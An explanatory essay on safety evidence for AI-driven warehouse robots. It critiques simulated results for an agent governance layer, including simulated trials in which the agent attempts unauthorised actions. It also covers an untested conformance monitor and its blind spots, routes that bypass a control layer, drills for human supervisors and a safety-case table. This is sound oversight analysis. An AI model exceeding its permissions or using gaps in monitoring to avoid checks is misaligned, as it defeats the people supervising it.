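The guarantee weakens as the assessor looks further ahead, dropping to about 93% for the next 100,000 stops. This favours putting robots into service in stages, as aviation has done with aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, but flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. Certification therefore needs to give enough confidence for perhaps only the first six months with a small number of aircraft. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer work that links each stage of a self-driving car's deployment to a bound of this kind. It also describes other work that carries evidence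 across a software change if there is good reason to think the change was an improvement.

Two warehouse robots, each making 20 scanner stops an hour, would make a total of 10,000 stops in about 250 hours. The calculation covers only design faults in the software. Parts that wear out have to be covered by the failure-rate calculation and the maintenance plan.

### A "100% block" in simulation

Percentages from tests of agent software can look like evidence of physical safety. Qin and colleagues ran experiments on their governance layer, which checks a robot agent's calls and watches their execution. The results are worth examining closely because they are detailed and some are easy to misread.

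The tests ran in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with a Universal Robots arm on a mobile base, and used no physical robot. The program ran 200 trials with each of five random seeds. In half of the trials, the agent attempted something it had no permission to do. In the rest, the program introduced a disturbance during a permitted action, such as excessive force, entry into a forbidden zone or a person coming close. Qin and colleagues compared the layer with five alternatives, including two filters that check a plan only before the robot moves. Those filters intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, the same share as the layer, so the layer's advantage over them is in what happens after the robot starts moving.

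The layer detected 61.3% of violations there, while the two filters detected none. By type, it detected 73.5% of excessive speeds, 50.3% of zone violations and 24.8% of cases of a person coming too close. The simulation used no real sensor. It decided each detection by chance, using a sensitivity that the researchers had set for each of four operating environments: 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. These settings average 0.60, close to the measured 61.3%. The layer reacted to people only in the environment with the 0.9 setting, which came up in a quarter of trials. A quarter of 0.9 is 22.5%, close to the measured 24.8%.

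The detection rates therefore mostly reproduce the settings. Qin and colleagues address this objection by varying the sensitivity from 0 to 1, which raised detection from 0% to 96.4% and lowered unsafe continuation from 79.6% to 0%. This confirms that the program responds to detections as designed, but it doesn't show what sensitivity a camera would achieve in a warehouse. Unsafe continuation was also 100% with the watching component removed, but only 79.6% with its sensitivity set to zero. Neither set-up detected anything, so something other than detection accounts for the 20-point difference.

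The "100% block" comes from a separate test of human approval. In an environment shared with people, the agent requested medium- and high-risk actions, some with approval and some without. A random number generator supplied the approvals. The layer refused every request that lacked approval, which is all the 100% measures. When the approval check was removed, all of those requests went ahead. Qin and colleagues say the test doesn't assess human judgement. It doesn't assess a physical stop either, because the layer refuses a request before the robot moves.

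Software records are the right evidence for claims about software, and in this case the evidence is strong. Qin and colleagues checked 240,000 logged decisions and found no action that had bypassed the layer's two checks. Their proof that no action can bypass them assumes that the layer is the only route to the motors. On a real robot, an input signal that starts a stored program would be another route, and someone would have to inspect the wiring to find it.

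### A monitor that nobody has tried

One way to close the gap between what software logs record and how a robot moves is to add a device that only collects evidence of the robot's behavior. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* specifies such a device, called the Independent Conformance Monitor. The paper sets eleven requirements for the device and traces each to a legal obligation or a physical constraint. Unlike most proposals for robot logging, it also gives each requirement a test procedure that an outside party can carry out.

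The proposal also derives three limits mathematically, two of which concern the monitor. First, the monitor is too slow to take part in a stop, so it can only record that a stop was late. Second, its calibration can leave a fixed position error of up to 5 cm, so it can't reliably tell a stopping distance of 0.30 m from one of 0.33 m, the maker's specified maximum.

The third limit is that the monitor can miss brake wear if it learns the robot's normal stopping distance under poor conditions. Suppose it learns this distance in the first minutes after switch-on, while damp brakes are giving stops of 0.45 m. It then accepts anything up to 0.45 m. When the brakes have dried and later wear until the robot needs 0.40 m to stop, the monitor reports no fault.

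The proposal states that it offers no empirical validation. The three limits follow from their assumptions, so they don't depend on a trial. But it is still unknown whether a monitor that meets all eleven requirements would detect real deterioration, how often it would raise a false alarm, and whether warehouses would keep it running. In a reasonable trial, researchers would fit monitors to several robots, have someone secretly introduce known defects such as worn brake pads or a shortened scanner zone, and compare the monitors' reports with high-speed camera measurements. Until someone has done this, a builder can use the eleven requirements as a design checklist but can't cite the monitor as proof that a robot is safe.

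The proposal also somewhat overstates its legal argument that EU law sets a defined consequence for missing evidence of a machine's behaviour. The product liability directive's presumption of a defect clearly applies when a builder withholds evidence, but it may not apply when nobody collected the data.

### A certified stop and an empty desk

Engineers who distrust logs can make the opposite mistake of treating a good stop as proof that people are in control. A warehouse robot could have a scanner stop that meets level d and a measured stopping distance of 0.30 m in every trial, and still spend an hour at two in the morning stacking totes in front of a fire exit with nobody at the supervisor's desk. Its brakes would work perfectly throughout. The login record would show at once that the desk was empty, which no test of the stopping mechanism could reveal.

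*CEDAR-42001* (2026) contains an example of this mismatch. It tests a method for assessing companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, on documents from an invented robot maker, Meridian Robotics. Meridian has an independent emergency stop chain and validated stopping distances, but its official list of controls records some as implemented with no evidence from operation. An invented example can't show how common the problem is, but this one is plausible, because the people who validate brakes often work in a different department from those who organise supervision.

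Zhu and Cai call an agent's autonomy verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm its success, its compliance with policy and its important side effects. The same standard should apply to human supervision. A login shows that someone's badge was at the desk, and a confirmation click every ten minutes shows that someone was using the mouse, but it takes a test to show whether that person would notice a problem.

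The warehouse can test its supervisors by staging harmless faults without warning, such as having a robot stop in a safe place and raise an alert. If supervisors respond correctly within a minute to all of 30 such alerts, then by the rule of three, the rate of missed or late responses is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. The alerts need to be spread across nights, weekends and the last hours of shifts in proportion to normal work, or the result will apply only to the hours when people are fresh. Even 10% is a high rate, which is another reason for the robot to stop before it asks for help.

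### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It starts from an overall claim, such as "this robot can work among packers in this warehouse", divides it into smaller claims that someone can check, and states the assumptions behind each. A buyer or assessor of the warehouse robot could use the following table to decide which claims to accept.

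| Claim | Software evidence | Physical and design evidence | Reject the claim if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red button works whatever the agent does | Safety controller's entries for the press, torque and brakes | Presses with the robot's computer frozen and the network cut; a fault test on each channel | One fault lets the robot keep driving |
| The robot stops before it reaches a packer | Wheel speed and scanner position for each stop | Distance measured from outside, in the worst permitted conditions | Any measured stop is longer than the zone allows |
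| The stop is reliable enough | Numbers of stops, faults and repairs; software versions | Circuit structure, failure-rate calculation, fault tests, maintenance | The only support is a count of good stops |
| The stopped robot is safe for people nearby | Arm position, grip, load and any later movement | Load-holding and manual-release tests; inspection by a person on site | Nobody looked under the load |
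| A supervisor could have intervened | Logins, confirmations, alerts, age of the video picture | Unannounced drills | The desk was empty or the picture was frozen |
| The supervisor's command stopped the robot | Times of the click, its arrival and the first drop in speed, with clock errors; all other stop signals | A timed test of the pause control, from click to standstill | Another signal came first, or the order is unknown |
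| The robot still works within its tested limits | Recorded speeds, loads, routes and model versions | The conditions covered by the original tests | Any recorded value is outside those conditions |

The safety case uses each of the two middle columns to check the other. Physical tests establish that the robot stops within 0.30 m with totes of up to 10 kg, and the software record has to show that the robot carries nothing heavier. If an entry from March shows a 14 kg tote, the test result doesn't cover that trip, even though the brakes haven't changed. Conversely, if the annual test measures a stopping distance of 0.38 m while months of wheel-speed data put every stop at 0.30 m, the wheels have probably been sliding, and every recorded distance that relies on wheel speed is in doubt.

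A safety case also has to include the evidence against it, such as failed trials, near misses and unanswered alerts, because an argument built only from successes would look the same for a safe robot and a dangerous one. Someone who didn't write the case should look for flaws in it, starting with the assumptions. In this warehouse, the weakest assumption is probably that packers stay out of reach of the arm while a tote is above the bench. The scanner can't confirm that and the agent's log doesn't record it, so the assessor has to watch the packers work.
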